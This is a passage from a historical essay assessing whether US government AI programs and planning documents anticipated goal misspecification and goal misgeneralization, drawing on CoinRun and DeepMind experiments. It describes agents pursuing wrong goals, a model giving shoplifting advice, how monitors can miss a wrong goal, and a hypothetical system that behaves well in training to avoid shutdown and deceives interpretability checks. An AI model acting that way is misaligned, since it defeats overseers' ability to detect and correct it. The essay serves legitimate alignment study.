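1. One group of teams would write software that generated novel situations in a domain such as chess or driving. The changes could affect the size of a board, the way pieces move or the objective of the game.
2. A second group would build systems that could recognize the changes and respond "appropriately and effectively". At least two of these teams would face each generator, and the surprises were supposed to be hard to predict.
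3. A government team would check the results and try the technology on a military problem.

DARPA told the first group that a key challenge was to expose the "inductive bias" of existing systems. Inductive bias is a learning method's tendency to pick up some patterns more readily than others. When several goals fit a system's training, this bias largely determines which one the system learns.

Suppose a program has learned checkers on a board with eight rows, where a piece that reaches the far edge becomes a king. It may have learned to reach either the far edge or row eight. On a board with ten rows, a program that learned to reach row eight moves its pieces there and leaves them. A SAIL-ON generator that enlarged the board would expose this wrong goal, even if the people who wrote the generator had never heard of goal misgeneralization.

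Changing the objective of the game tests whether the system can discover the new goal. It doesn't test for goal misgeneralization, in which the right goal stays the same but the system was never pursuing it.

The fourth program, Assured Autonomy, treated the problem as an engineering problem. DARPA (2017) announced it that August as a way to guarantee the safety of autonomous systems that learn. In a briefing for bidders, DARPA explained that engineers could show that a driver-operated electronic brake was safe, but could not do so for an automatic one that used a trained neural network to detect obstacles and kept learning how the car behaved. Program manager Sandeep Neema told Transportation Today that existing methods assumed systems "do not learn and evolve" once they are in use.

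Engineers normally write an assurance case, a chain of reasoning from evidence to a claim that the system meets a requirement. DARPA wanted engineers to keep that case up to date while the system operated. *Assured Autonomy* (2022), a page from DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, calls this "continual assurance". According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA asks industry to improve machine autonomy for safety-critical aircraft applications*, the solicitation covered design, monitoring during operation, updating the assurance case and a platform for experiments.

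Monitoring of this kind could catch some wrongly learned goals. A monitor can measure a car's distance to the nearest obstacle without identifying the goal the car has learned. This works as long as engineers can state the requirement and measure it on the road, which is much easier for a safe distance than for good advice.

### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the coin experiment that CNAS later described. The experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which a figure starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent learned by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a reward. It practiced on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, earning 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. In all these levels, the coin was at the right-hand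 end, next to a wall.

When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it, though it still avoided the enemies as well as before. The reward had been correct all along, since the agent had only ever earned points for getting the coin.

Other experiments by Langosco and colleagues, and by Shah and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, produced the same kind of failure in different ways:

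| Experiment | In training | Afterwards | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in a maze | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the upper right corner |
| Shapes in a maze | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |
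| Colored spheres | A partner that visits the spheres in the right order | A partner that visits them in the wrong order | Followed the partner and lost points |
| Apples and monsters | Games of 25 steps, with monsters nearly always present | Games of 200 steps, with the monsters mostly gone | Kept collecting shields at the expense of apples |
| Arithmetic by a language model | Ten examples, each with two unknown values | Problems with no unknown values | Asked needless questions, such as what 6 was |

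The maze with shapes is the least clear case because the agent was wrong only if its designers wanted it to seek lines rather than yellow things. The reward had never distinguished the two.

Establishing what an agent like this has learned takes some care. The coin agent might have been running to the wall rather than simply to the right, so Langosco and colleagues built a wall that it could pass through. In all 114 trials in which it reached the wall, it kept going. Yet the part of the agent that estimated future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. The network had learned two wrong goals, moving right and reaching the wall, instead of getting the coin.

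Scores can also hide the problem by making an agent look partly successful. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 new levels. A crude program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent was hitting the coin on its way past. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall until time ran out, with the coin visible behind it.

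Shah and colleagues warn that they and others built many of these examples on purpose, so the experiments show that the failure can happen but not how common it is. The colored spheres example is an exception, because DeepMind researchers had trained that agent for a different study and it turned out to have the flaw.

### Why training can't settle the goal

Recall that R is the objective the designers give the system and G is the goal it ends up pursuing. Write R(*s*, *a*) for the reward that R assigns to action *a* in situation *s*, and G(*s*, *a*) for the reward that G would assign. Suppose that

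R(*s*, *a*) = G(*s*, *a*) for every *s* and *a* that occur in training.

The learning algorithm receives only the numbers. If the designers had meant G, the algorithm would have received the same numbers and made the same adjustments. So no amount of training on those situations can distinguish R from G. The algorithm's inductive bias, and sometimes chance, determines which one the system learns.

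Armstrong and colleagues state the resulting failure in terms of policies, the rules by which an agent chooses its actions. Let π be the agent's policy, and let π(R) and π(G) be the best policies for the two goals. The agent has misgeneralized if

- in the training situations, π ≈ π(G) ≈ π(R), and
- in the new situations, π ≈ π(G), but π(G) differs from π(R).

Shah and colleagues also require that the system be capable of achieving R in the new situations. Otherwise, the failure is ordinary incompetence.

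A small example by Shah and colleagues makes the algebra concrete. Alice wants an assistant to learn her taste in flights from her past bookings. She scores a flight as −1 × price − 5 × stops − 3 if it flies at night. The assistant settles on +1 × price − 5 × stops + 2 if it flies at night, so it thinks she likes expensive night flights. The first three flights below are a choice from its training, and the last two are an invented new choice:

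| Flight | Price | Stops | Night? | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training A | 7 | 0 | Yes | **−10** | **9** |
| Training B | 4 | 1 | Yes | −12 | 1 |
| Training C | 8 | 1 | No | −13 | 3 |
| New D | 4 | 0 | No | **−4** | 4 |
| New E | 9 | 0 | Yes | −12 | **11** |

Both formulas pick flight A because it is the only one without a stop, so the assistant predicts Alice's choice correctly. But when it is offered D and E, it books the expensive night flight.

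An agent can learn the wrong goal even if that goal doesn't exactly match the intended one during training. In the game with keys and chests, the agent earned nothing for a key it never used, so its training contained evidence against collecting keys for their own sake. But chests were plentiful, so collecting keys worked well enough. The agent that collected shields also never earned points for them.

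A small change to the training levels may fix goal misgeneralization, if someone can find the right change. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough. In both cases the researchers already knew that position was the problem. Walker's complaint that training can't cover every eventuality applies here too, since a designer has to guess which features that stayed constant in training will matter later.

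### More competence, larger losses

Contextual adaptation would make a system more competent in new situations. Suppose an agent can complete a share *c* of new levels, and its wrong goal happens to bring it to the coin in a share *q* of the levels it completes. An equally competent agent with the right goal would get the coin in a share *c*. The loss from having the wrong goal is therefore

*c* − *cq* = *c*(1 − *q*).

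If *q* is 0.2 and *c* is 0.6, the loss is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If better adaptation raises *c* to 0.95, the loss grows to 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. The agent with the wrong goal collects slightly more coins by luck, 0.19 per level instead of 0.12, but it falls further short of what it could have collected with the right goal.

Running past a coin in a game does no damage. But if each completed run toward the wrong goal did damage *D*, the expected damage would rise from 0.48*D* to 0.76*D*, and a less capable agent would be safer. Less capable agents did better in the experiment with spheres, where an agent that did nothing or moved at random usually scored 0 or 1, while the trained agent followed its misleading partner and scored far below zero.

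*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) applies the same reasoning to systems that plan with a model of the world. A better model reduces blunders, but if the system has learned a biased representation of what counts as reward, it also helps the system plan "more competently towards the wrong goal". Launchbury's third-wave systems were meant to build explanatory models of the world, so the warning applies directly to them. In the terms of the example, DARPA was paying to raise *c*, which has no effect on *q*.

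### What adaptation and monitoring can do

DARPA's defenders can reasonably argue that the coin agent failed partly because its training had ended. A lifelong learner would keep receiving rewards, discover that reaching the right-hand end no longer earned one, and start looking for the coin. This argument is correct but incomplete, and L2M's results suggest that such a system might learn the new layout quickly.

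But continued learning can correct an agent's behavior too late. Shah and colleagues tested an agent that never stopped learning and earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. The best policy was to chop slowly when trees were scarce. At first the agent was so bad at chopping that getting faster always earned it more reward, and by the time chopping faster became a mistake, it had cut down nearly all the trees. After a long period with almost no reward, it learned restraint and the trees recovered, but only because the researchers had let trees grow back, very slowly, on bare ground. When they removed that rule, the agent cut down every tree and had no more reward to learn from.

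An agent can also receive feedback and not change its behavior. The researchers gave the agent with the misleading partner its own score as an input, but it kept following the partner even as the score fell. In training its partner had always been right, so the agent had never needed to stop following when its score dropped.

Accurate feedback is also scarce for many tasks. A game's score is available immediately, but someone who asks for a legal strategy may not know for years whether it was a good one. When the work is too difficult for people to check, adaptation depends on scalable oversight and can't replace it.

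Monitoring can work without a reward. In L2M, Teledyne Scientific's team added a monitor to an agent that played the video game Pong. The monitor predicted the next screen, compared the prediction with patterns from past games, and overrode the agent's move when its uncertainty was high. A similar monitor might detect a coin in an odd place, but it might not, because every CoinRun level is new and the coin looks the same. Such a monitor detects unfamiliar situations, so it could miss an agent acting on a wrong goal in a situation that looks ordinary.

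A flag is most useful if it leads to the right question. Armstrong and colleagues tried this with a method their company had developed:

1. The agent trained on ordinary levels, with the coin on the right.
2. It explored 50 new levels without receiving any reward, and saved what it saw.
3. The method produced two hypotheses about what the reward had been for, which matched reaching the right-hand end and reaching the coin.
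4. A person looked at one picture for each hypothesis and chose the coin.
5. The agent trained further, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward.

It then got the coin in 71.70% of new levels, against 59.13% for the ordinary agent. A version that pursued both goals at once without asking anyone got it in 65.42%. One answer from a person helped this much because the system had already found the two goals and shown where they differed. Armstrong and colleagues' claim to have solved the CoinRun problem is generous, because the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. Choosing between two pictures is also about the easiest kind of oversight. Still, the method combines the two abilities that DARPA was funding, recognizing novelty and adapting to it, and adds a check on the goal.

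### Did AI need a third wave?

DARPA forecast that statistical learning would remain rigid and that machines would need something new in order to adapt. Highnam was more cautious, telling reporters in July 2019 that "we haven't completed the second wave", according to DSIAC's *Algorithmic Warfare* (2019). One of the three aims of AI Next was to make second-wave methods more robust.

In *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning*, Alspector and Dietterich (2020) listed tasks that had resisted machine learning, including extended conversation, which they thought required each speaker to reason about what the other believed. They presumed that researchers lacked an effective way to represent the necessary knowledge. Within about three years, language models were holding long conversations with millions of people. Developers built these models without first working out how to represent beliefs, mainly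 by training neural networks on far more text with far more computing power and then adjusting them with human feedback.

Through scaled-up statistical learning, language models also gained the ability to pick up tasks from a few examples, which Launchbury had expected of the third wave. For example, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked arithmetic examples in which it had to ask for two unknown values before answering. Without retraining, Gopher handled problems with one unknown value and with three.

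In the same experiment, adaptation did not prevent goal misgeneralization. When a problem had no unknown values, Gopher asked a pointless question before answering, although it was instructed to answer once it had all the values. It had learned the goal of asking at least one question, which fitted all ten examples, and it pursued that goal competently.

The forecast was right that adaptation mattered but mostly wrong about where it would come from. Examples in a prompt don't change a language model's network, so L2M's problem of learning permanently without forgetting is still a real one. DARPA also kept looking for ways to combine learning with explicit reasoning, issuing a solicitation for its ANSR program in 2022 and seeking similar work in CLARA. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine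 learning*, the reason for CLARA is that machine learning alone is difficult to explain and verify, which is a better argument for such research than the inability to adapt.

### Wrong goals in language models

Goal misgeneralization is harder to identify in language models than in games. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that gave detailed advice on shoplifting although its developers had trained it to be harmless. The model may have learned to be informative whatever the question, which would be goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told the people rating the model's answers to put helpfulness first, so the ratings may have favored the bad answer, in which case the fault would be a misspecified goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both failures can occur in the same system.

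Shah and colleagues suggest several ways to make a system more likely to learn the right goal. Developers can train it on more varied situations, as the researchers did with the coin. They can keep all the goals that fit the training data and have the system defer to people where those goals conflict, though a system that acts only when none of them conflict may be too cautious to be useful. They can also study which goals a learning method tends to produce, then change the method to favor the right one.

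The formal argument shows that rewards can't distinguish two goals that match throughout training, but the last suggestion implies that developers may still be able to influence which one the system learns. Shah and colleagues add that no combination of the techniques available in 2022 was a complete solution.

Shah and colleagues expect the worst failures from a system that knows its developers would shut it down if it misbehaved. Such a system could pursue a wrong goal and still behave perfectly throughout training. Better feedback would not help much, because the system would already know what people wanted. They suggest examining its internal computation instead, which is closer to XAI's network dissection than to contextual adaptation. They warn that a system might learn to deceive the people running those checks too.

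### How the four programs fare

| | Named a wrong goal? | Funded work on it? | Could the method expose one? | Later use in alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong Learning Machines | Not in DARPA's announcements | Only on limits and monitoring | Not while correct rewards continued | None clear |
| Machine Common Sense | Not in Highnam's account | No, but it funded models of others' intentions | No, it measured understanding | None clear |
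| SAIL-ON | Nearly, in its concern with hidden assumptions | Partly, as one kind of novelty | Yes, if evaluators examined behavior as well as scores | None clear |
| Assured Autonomy | Not in DARPA's announcements | Only on monitoring | Yes, for requirements that engineers could measure in use | None clear |

SAIL-ON deserves the most credit. DARPA published its solicitation in March 2019, two years before the coin experiment. Researchers had been discussing related worries informally since at least 2016, according to Langosco and colleagues, but no one had demonstrated the failure in a trained agent. DARPA saw that systems absorb assumptions nobody wrote down, and it paid independent teams to break those assumptions. SAIL-ON falls short on the first test because DARPA's description of the problem covered systems that would fail to cope with novelty, but not systems that would cope and pursue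 the wrong goal.

That omission also affects the third test. A system that blunders and a system that heads straight for the wrong target can get the same low score, so an evaluator who looks only at scores will treat both as failures to adapt. Langosco and colleagues showed how to separate them in a simple grid. They calculated how likely it was that a path came from a system pursuing a goal rather than one following fixed reactions. A path straight to the target's former location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, while a wandering path had a 7% probability. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds, but seeing an agent jump at a wall for the rest of a level would often be enough to tell the two failures apart.

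Alspector and Dietterich provide one sign that people close to DARPA saw a connection with larger worries about control. They mention the question of whether learning systems will lead to "a superintelligence beyond human control". They reply that such systems are still very far from general intelligence, then say that DARPA is addressing "many aspects of AI safety", naming SAIL-ON and Assured Autonomy among its programs. They don't explain how research on novelty would keep a more capable system under control, an explanation that would have been strong evidence of foresight in 2020.

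The work that established goal misgeneralization as a research subject had little visible connection to these programs. Researchers at OpenAI created CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues received funding from Open Philanthropy and the AI Safety Camp, which brings together people who want to try alignment research. One of them, Lee Sharkey, also had support from the German Research Foundation, but that government money came through general science funding, not a state AI program.

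## Did planning documents name the problems?

The US government named goal misspecification in a national research plan in October 2016, and defined it much as alignment researchers do. Earlier defense documents had covered trust, testing and unpredictable behavior, but not the possibility that a system's goal could be wrong. The officials who named the problem gave it no budget, program or measure of progress. In a companion report, they advised that long-term fears about AI should have little effect on policy.

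### Defense planning before the term arrived

In 2012 the Pentagon worried mainly that it used too little autonomy. It had asked the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts, for ways to use autonomous systems "more aggressively". The Board's report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), describes the fear of computers "taking uncontrolled action" as a misperception that was slowing the adoption of useful equipment. The Board answered that people supervise every autonomous system "at some level" and that designers build limits into the software.

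That answer suits a drone that flies between waypoints under rules an engineer wrote. It is much less reassuring about a system that learns, because training determines part of what the system pursues. The agent in CoinRun, for example, learned to run to the right, although nobody designed it to.

The Board wanted one operator to manage several drones, with a person still making critical decisions such as whether to fire. About a third of the staff behind Air Force drones were already processing and interpreting sensor data, and they were struggling to keep up, so the Board proposed handing more of that work to software. Research on scalable oversight starts from the same difficulty, that there is more work than people can check, but the Board treated it as a staffing problem. Its proposal would give the analysts another system to supervise, and that system could determine which images they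 saw.

The Defense Science Board was further ahead on testing. No unmanned autonomous system had formally completed operational testing before the military fielded it, because the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had left no time. Staff at test ranges also ran scripted tests. When a vehicle left its planned path, they often aborted the test, and in many cases safety devices damaged or destroyed the vehicle. The Board wanted testers to let a system reach the mission's goals in unscripted ways and to judge it by whether it reached them. It also asked for research on interfaces that would make the basis of a system's decisions clearer. Unscripted tests could reveal a wrong goal if the missions varied enough, but a system like the coin agent would pass if every mission resembled its training.

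The Defense Science Board returned to the subject in its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016). The Pentagon again instructed it to find the problems standing in the way of "greater operational use of autonomy" (Zenko, *The Pentagon Plans for Autonomous Systems*). The Board concluded that autonomy had reached a "tipping point" in value and that the department should speed up its use immediately (extracts in the blog post *Defense Science Board report on Autonomous Systems*, 2016). The study's abstract mentions "potential perils" alongside the benefits (*Defense Science Board Summer Study on Autonomy*, listed under Llorens). The Board stopped gathering information in August 2015, ten months before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out, so it could not have drawn on that paper.

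Between the two studies, *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) presented the defense department's research priorities to an industry conference. The president's budget for 2015 included $149 million for autonomy research, apparently with about $9 million of that for testing and verification. Bornstein's four hard problems for testing were the number of possible decisions, unpredictable environments, emergent behavior, and handoffs between person and machine. The term "goal misspecification" does not appear in the slides.

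Other parts of the roadmap come closer to alignment. Bornstein thought it would be hard to get machines to understand a "commander's intent", the purpose behind an order. A machine that understood the purpose could notice when following the order literally would defeat that purpose. Bornstein also described the Army's Autonomous Squad Member, a ground robot with an early ability to choose new goals for itself in unanticipated situations. The Army was working on ways to show soldiers what the robot intended to do, which would help them notice a bad choice. But the slides contain no test of whether the robot's new goals were good ones. Bornstein listed the lack of a way to assess the safety of systems that "learn and alter behavior over time" among the lasting gaps.

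### What researchers told the White House

In 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy held four workshops on AI, one of them on safety and control, and asked the public for comments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment, reprinted parts of the comments in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. It chose comments about safety and the long-term future, so the selection doesn't show how common each view was.

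The most specific reply came from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research center that Nick Bostrom directed. It listed scalable oversight, interruptibility, reward hacking and value learning as "shovel ready" topics, meaning researchers could start on them at once. Ian Goodfellow, then at OpenAI, wrote that systems would have to learn what people want without needing specific rules. He added that public funding could help researchers "address the challenge early rather than trying to react to serious problems".

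Alex Kozak of X, Google's laboratory for ambitious projects, also endorsed the topics in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and gave the example of a cleaning robot that covers up a mess instead of removing it. Manuel Beltran of Boeing wrote that general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". Andrew Critch of MIRI wanted AI researchers to learn from computer security, where engineers spend much of their time trying to break into their own systems.

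The skeptics mostly argued against something other than misspecified goals. The US Chamber of Commerce replied that fears of rogue AI rest on the idea that machines can acquire a will of their own, but a machine can pursue a misspecified goal without one, because it does what its faulty instructions require. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belong in science fiction.

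Stephen Smith's reply for AAAI, the main professional society for AI researchers, shows that the two camps overlapped. Smith reported that most AI researchers doubted the prospects of superintelligent AI, but he also called for government to fund a new discipline of AI safety engineering. He wanted government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could still oversee them.

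### The plan that named goal misspecification

*The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) sets out seven strategies for federally funded research and divides the history of AI into three waves. The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government, published the plan, and John Launchbury of DARPA served on the task force that developed it.

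The fourth strategy, on safety and security, opens with four challenges. The Council cited Bornstein's roadmap for them, but the two lists differ:

| Hard problems in the 2015 roadmap | Safety challenges in the 2016 plan |
|---|---|
| Too many possible decisions to test; unpredictable environments | Complex and uncertain environments |
| Emergent behavior, from interactions between systems | Emergent behavior, from learning after deployment |
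| Handoffs and communication between operator and machine | Human-machine interactions |
| No counterpart | Goal misspecification |

The Council explained that human goals are difficult to translate into computer instructions, so the programmed goals "may not match the goals that were intended by the programmer". In the notation used earlier, R differs from U. Someone therefore deliberately added the problem to a list that had not contained it. It is unclear who, but a footnote to the sentence just after the list cites likely sources, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a survey of responses to catastrophic risk from general AI, and the 2016 paper by Russell and colleagues.

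The other two alignment problems are missing from the list. The entry on emergent behavior concerns systems that keep learning after deployment, but the coin agent had stopped learning before its goal caused it to misbehave. The entry on complex environments covers conditions that designers never considered, but it doesn't distinguish a system that fails in those conditions from one that competently pursues a different goal.

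The safety strategy ends with a subsection called "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment". It consists of two sentences, about 90 words in all. The first raises the possibility of "recursive self-improvement", in which software makes substantial changes to itself. The second calls for research on four ways to keep such systems safe:

- monitoring that checks whether a system's behavior still matches its designers' original goals
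- confinement, to keep a system from getting out while people evaluate it
- value learning, in which a system infers what its users want
- value frameworks that a system provably cannot change by modifying itself

Lenat had used a simple version of the last idea in 1983, when he kept EURISKO from rewriting part of its own code. The idea is hard to reconcile with the Council's warning about misspecified goals, because a framework that perfectly protects the programmed goal also protects any mistake in it. People would need a way to change the goal that the system couldn't use, and the subsection doesn't include one.

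The Future of Humanity Institute's four topics give another measure of how much of the advice got through:

| Topic | Question in the institute's reply | Closest passage in the safety strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | How can a system behave as intended when feedback becomes scarce or stops? | None |
| Interruptibility | How can designers avoid giving a system a reason to resist human interference? | Users should be able to recover control of a system |
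| Reward hacking | How can designers avoid destructive solutions that satisfy the objective literally? | Goal misspecification, which is often the cause |
| Value learning | How can a system infer preferences without direct feedback, even from imperfectly rational users? | Value learning, for self-modifying systems |

The National Science and Technology Council tied value learning to self-modifying systems, which makes the need for it look distant. But systems that never modify their own code can need it too, such as a medical advice program that has to account for what its patients want.

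Elsewhere in the plan, the Council discussed how to make AI systems follow legal and ethical rules. One proposal was to pair the system doing the work with a separate monitor that assesses each action, much as developers now use one model to check another. The Council also wrote that people and AI systems "must share common goals". These passages suggest that the Council understood that an AI system's goals could differ from people's.

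The research it described was mostly about other failures. On verification and validation, the Council distinguished between meeting a specification and meeting the user's needs, as Russell and colleagues did. It then turned to detecting, diagnosing and repairing malfunctions, and gave the example of a NASA monitoring program that Lockheed Martin tried on a cargo plane to predict valve failures. A fault detector may find nothing wrong with a system whose goal is misspecified, because that system isn't malfunctioning.

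Like Prabhakar's scores for the three waves, the strategy on measurement leaves out whether a system pursues the intended goal. The Council wanted standard metrics for accuracy, complexity, trust, risk, explainability, bias, performance relative to people and economic impact, among other things, but none of the metrics it named would measure this.

The plan also did not commit anyone to act. The Council stated that the plan did not define research agendas for federal agencies, which had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. The agencies would continue to follow their own missions and budgets, while coordinating so that their combined research was consistent with the plan. An agency could ignore goal misspecification and still comply by working on one of the other topics.

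### The case for waiting

The companion report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, came from another committee of the same Council. MIRI reprints the report's main passages on general AI. The committee defined general AI as a system at least as capable as a person "across the full range of cognitive tasks". It agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that such AI would not arrive "for at least decades", and concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

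The committee argued that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It said the best preparation was to address existing risks to privacy, security and safety, and to fund research on more advanced AI and on ways to handle the problems it might bring. MIRI welcomed the advice on research and called the result "very promising".

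The argument works for policies that are worth having anyway, such as better security. It works less well for research that takes a long time. If general AI arrives in year *T* and the necessary alignment research takes *L* years, the research has to start by *T* − *L*. With *T* = 2040 and *L* = 20, the deadline was 2020. A government that thought the fears might be justified would therefore have had an added reason to hurry. The committee partly conceded this by advising investment in research, but it set no amount or date.

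President Obama made a similar case in an interview with *Wired* that October. He thought general AI was "still a reasonably long way away" and wanted his national security team to focus on nearer threats. He favored watching for benchmarks that would show general intelligence coming over three or five decades, so that a later generation could "see it coming and figure it out". This approach assumes the warning signs will be clear and leave enough time to act. Russell replied to that assumption three years later with his asteroid comparison.

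### What JASON dismissed and what it found

JASON is a group of independent scientists who advise the US government. Its 2017 study, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence*, is often remembered for its statement that, to most computer scientists, the claimed existential threats from AI "seem at best uninformed". JASON recommended that the Pentagon's research on general AI be "modest".

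In 2016, an official in the Pentagon's research office referred to the 2015 open letter on AI, which Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had signed. The official asked whether anyone could verify and control AI agents well enough to ensure "that these systems do what we want them to do", which is the alignment problem in plain words. JASON answered that verification and validation were "immature", and urged the department to help turn AI into a proper engineering discipline.

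JASON's explanation of why this would be hard is the best technical passage in any of these documents. JASON found deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, weak on what engineers call the "ilities", such as reliability, maintainability, accountability and verifiability. A large network has millions or billions of learned values, so nobody can work out how it will respond to every possible input. JASON's example was a network that recognized a panda in an image with 57.7% confidence. After researchers added a pattern too faint for people to see, the network identified the panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

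Two of JASON's other observations come close to the alignment problems:

- Networks that engineers optimize for the same job but train differently "in the tails will likely give different results". The tails are the rare cases. In goal misgeneralization, too, equally good results in training can hide different behavior elsewhere. JASON was describing differences in outputs, though, and did not suggest that each network might be pursuing a goal of its own.
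- Some errors are much worse than others in real use, and commercial experience suggested that designers struggle to think of all the bad ones in advance. A training score that counts every error equally is therefore a misspecified objective. JASON proposed extra training data for the errors that designers could foresee, and quick changes to the system for the rest.

JASON also recommended testing AI systems beyond the limits of expected behavior to look for unexpected weaknesses. Such tests could expose a wrong goal, and they go further than anything in the Council's safety strategy.

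JASON made these findings but still dismissed the larger fears because it associated them with machines that set their own goals. It argued that existing military systems were "not even a small step" toward that ability. The Army's squad robot had very limited abilities but could select new goals, which suggests that the distinction was less clear than JASON thought. A more important objection is that Russell's argument requires only a capable machine and a person who gives it the wrong goal. JASON's description of reinforcement learning treated the score that the computer optimizes as given, which is the assumption that Russell disputes.

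### How the forecasts have fared

Most experts in 2016 thought general AI was probably decades away. That was a reasonable view, and JASON had a good historical argument for it. In 1997 *The New York Times* had reported that a computer would need something like human intuition to beat a champion at Go. When Google's AlphaGo beat one in 2016, it used neural networks, a fast search through possible moves and reinforcement learning, and it could do nothing but play Go. A computer had beaten the chess champion in a similar way. JASON inferred that impressive results on narrow tasks gave little evidence about general intelligence.

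The officials were too confident, however, even by the evidence they cited. The White House committee mentioned a survey in which half of the AI researchers put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 50% or more. Suppose the chance is the same every year and reaches a total of 50% over the 24 years from 2016 to 2040. The chance of arrival within *n* years is then 1 − 0.5^(*n*/24), which is about 25% by 2026 and 44% by 2036. If "at least decades" means at least twenty years, the middle respondent would have given the official forecast a 44% chance of being wrong. Real forecasters probably expect less in the early years, which would lower both figures, and such surveys may attract people who already take the subject seriously. Even so, the survey doesn't support saying without qualification that general AI would not come for decades.

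Ten years later, AI still falls short of people at some cognitive tasks, so the forecast has not failed, though nobody can confirm it before 2036. The reasoning behind it now looks much weaker. The committee wrote that attempts to reach general AI by expanding narrow AI had "made little headway". JASON saw no sign of a revolution in general AI and expected deep learning to affect it "only modestly". Developers then expanded models trained on one narrow task, predicting the next word of a text, until the models could hold conversations, write software and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

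JASON had described that task in its own report, explaining that engineers could train a network on sentences one word at a time, with the next word as the desired output, and then use it to translate or answer questions. Like nearly everyone in January 2017, JASON treated this as one technique among many.

JASON was more careful in another passage. It showed a picture of a street musician and noted that no machine could discuss whether a passer-by would put money in the musician's tip bag, but added that a large enough data set might make this possible. Models that handle both images and text can now discuss such questions easily. JASON's optimism about self-driving cars was less justified. It judged that policy was holding them back more than technology, but developers needed years of further technical work before driverless taxis became common in even a few cities.

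The White House committee had also collected three kinds of milestones, suggested by researchers, that would show general AI was approaching. The first was success at broader and less structured tasks, such as cleaning a house as well as a person does. The second was a single method that covers many domains, and the third was transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned in one area to others. Large language models had largely reached the second and third by the early 2020s, while progress on household robots has been much slower. Obama's plan to watch for benchmarks therefore had some merit, because the signs did appear, though within about six years rather than the decades he had imagined.

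### Foresight or a list of topics?

The government revised the research plan in 2019 and 2023. The 2019 update kept the 2016 passages on goal misspecification and long-term value alignment, but its new material was mostly about attacks, such as altering a system's inputs to cause errors or tampering with its training data so that it learns the wrong behavior. The programs it highlighted, including GARD and TrojAI, dealt with the same threats.

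The 2023 update, published six months after ChatGPT's release, reorganized the safety strategy into two parts, building safe AI and securing it, and dropped the separate subsection on long-term safety and value alignment. But it was blunter about the stakes, mentioning an existential risk from general AI that might arise through self-modifying systems or in other ways. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan called for research on interpretability and control.

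There is a good case for calling the 2016 plan foresight. The National Science and Technology Council went beyond the roadmap's list by including a passage about programmed goals that differ from intended ones, which is far stronger evidence of foresight than another line about trust. The plan also came five years before Langosco and colleagues demonstrated goal misgeneralization in a trained agent, when few people outside the field had heard of alignment. The Council also had a reason to support public funding, since it wanted the government to concentrate on research that industry was unlikely to pay for.

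The argument against crediting the Council with foresight is that it was repeating what researchers had just published. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was four months old, and the public replies had arrived over the summer. The officials deserve credit for putting a new idea into a national plan that quickly, but this shows attentiveness more than foresight. The plan therefore passes the first of the four tests for one of the three main alignment problems. It fails the second because it funded nothing, and the third because it proposed no measurement that could detect a wrong goal.

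The plan also makes it harder to excuse the programs that followed. DARPA issued its XAI solicitation two months before the plan, so it could not have drawn on it, but Lifelong Learning Machines, AI Next and SAIL-ON all came later. By then Launchbury, a director of one of DARPA's offices, had served on the task force that named goal misspecification. A few months after the plan came out, he presented the Tay chatbot as a lesson about skewed training data rather than a misspecified goal.

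## When did governments fund alignment research?

The US government opened its first funding call aimed at alignment problems in February 2023, more than six years after it named goal misspecification in a national plan. Britain followed in 2025 with a larger fund. China has offered a few small grants. The European Union has spent tens of millions of euros on "trustworthy AI" but has apparently run no program on alignment itself. Researchers had already demonstrated specification gaming and goal misgeneralization by 2023, so these governments were responding to a known problem.

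### The United States

The American call came from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research outside medicine. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20 million over two years, enough for about nine awards a year. It distinguished obvious blunders, such as crashes, from "silent failures", such as "competently achieving unintended objectives". None of the DARPA solicitations from 2016 to 2019 described the problem so directly.

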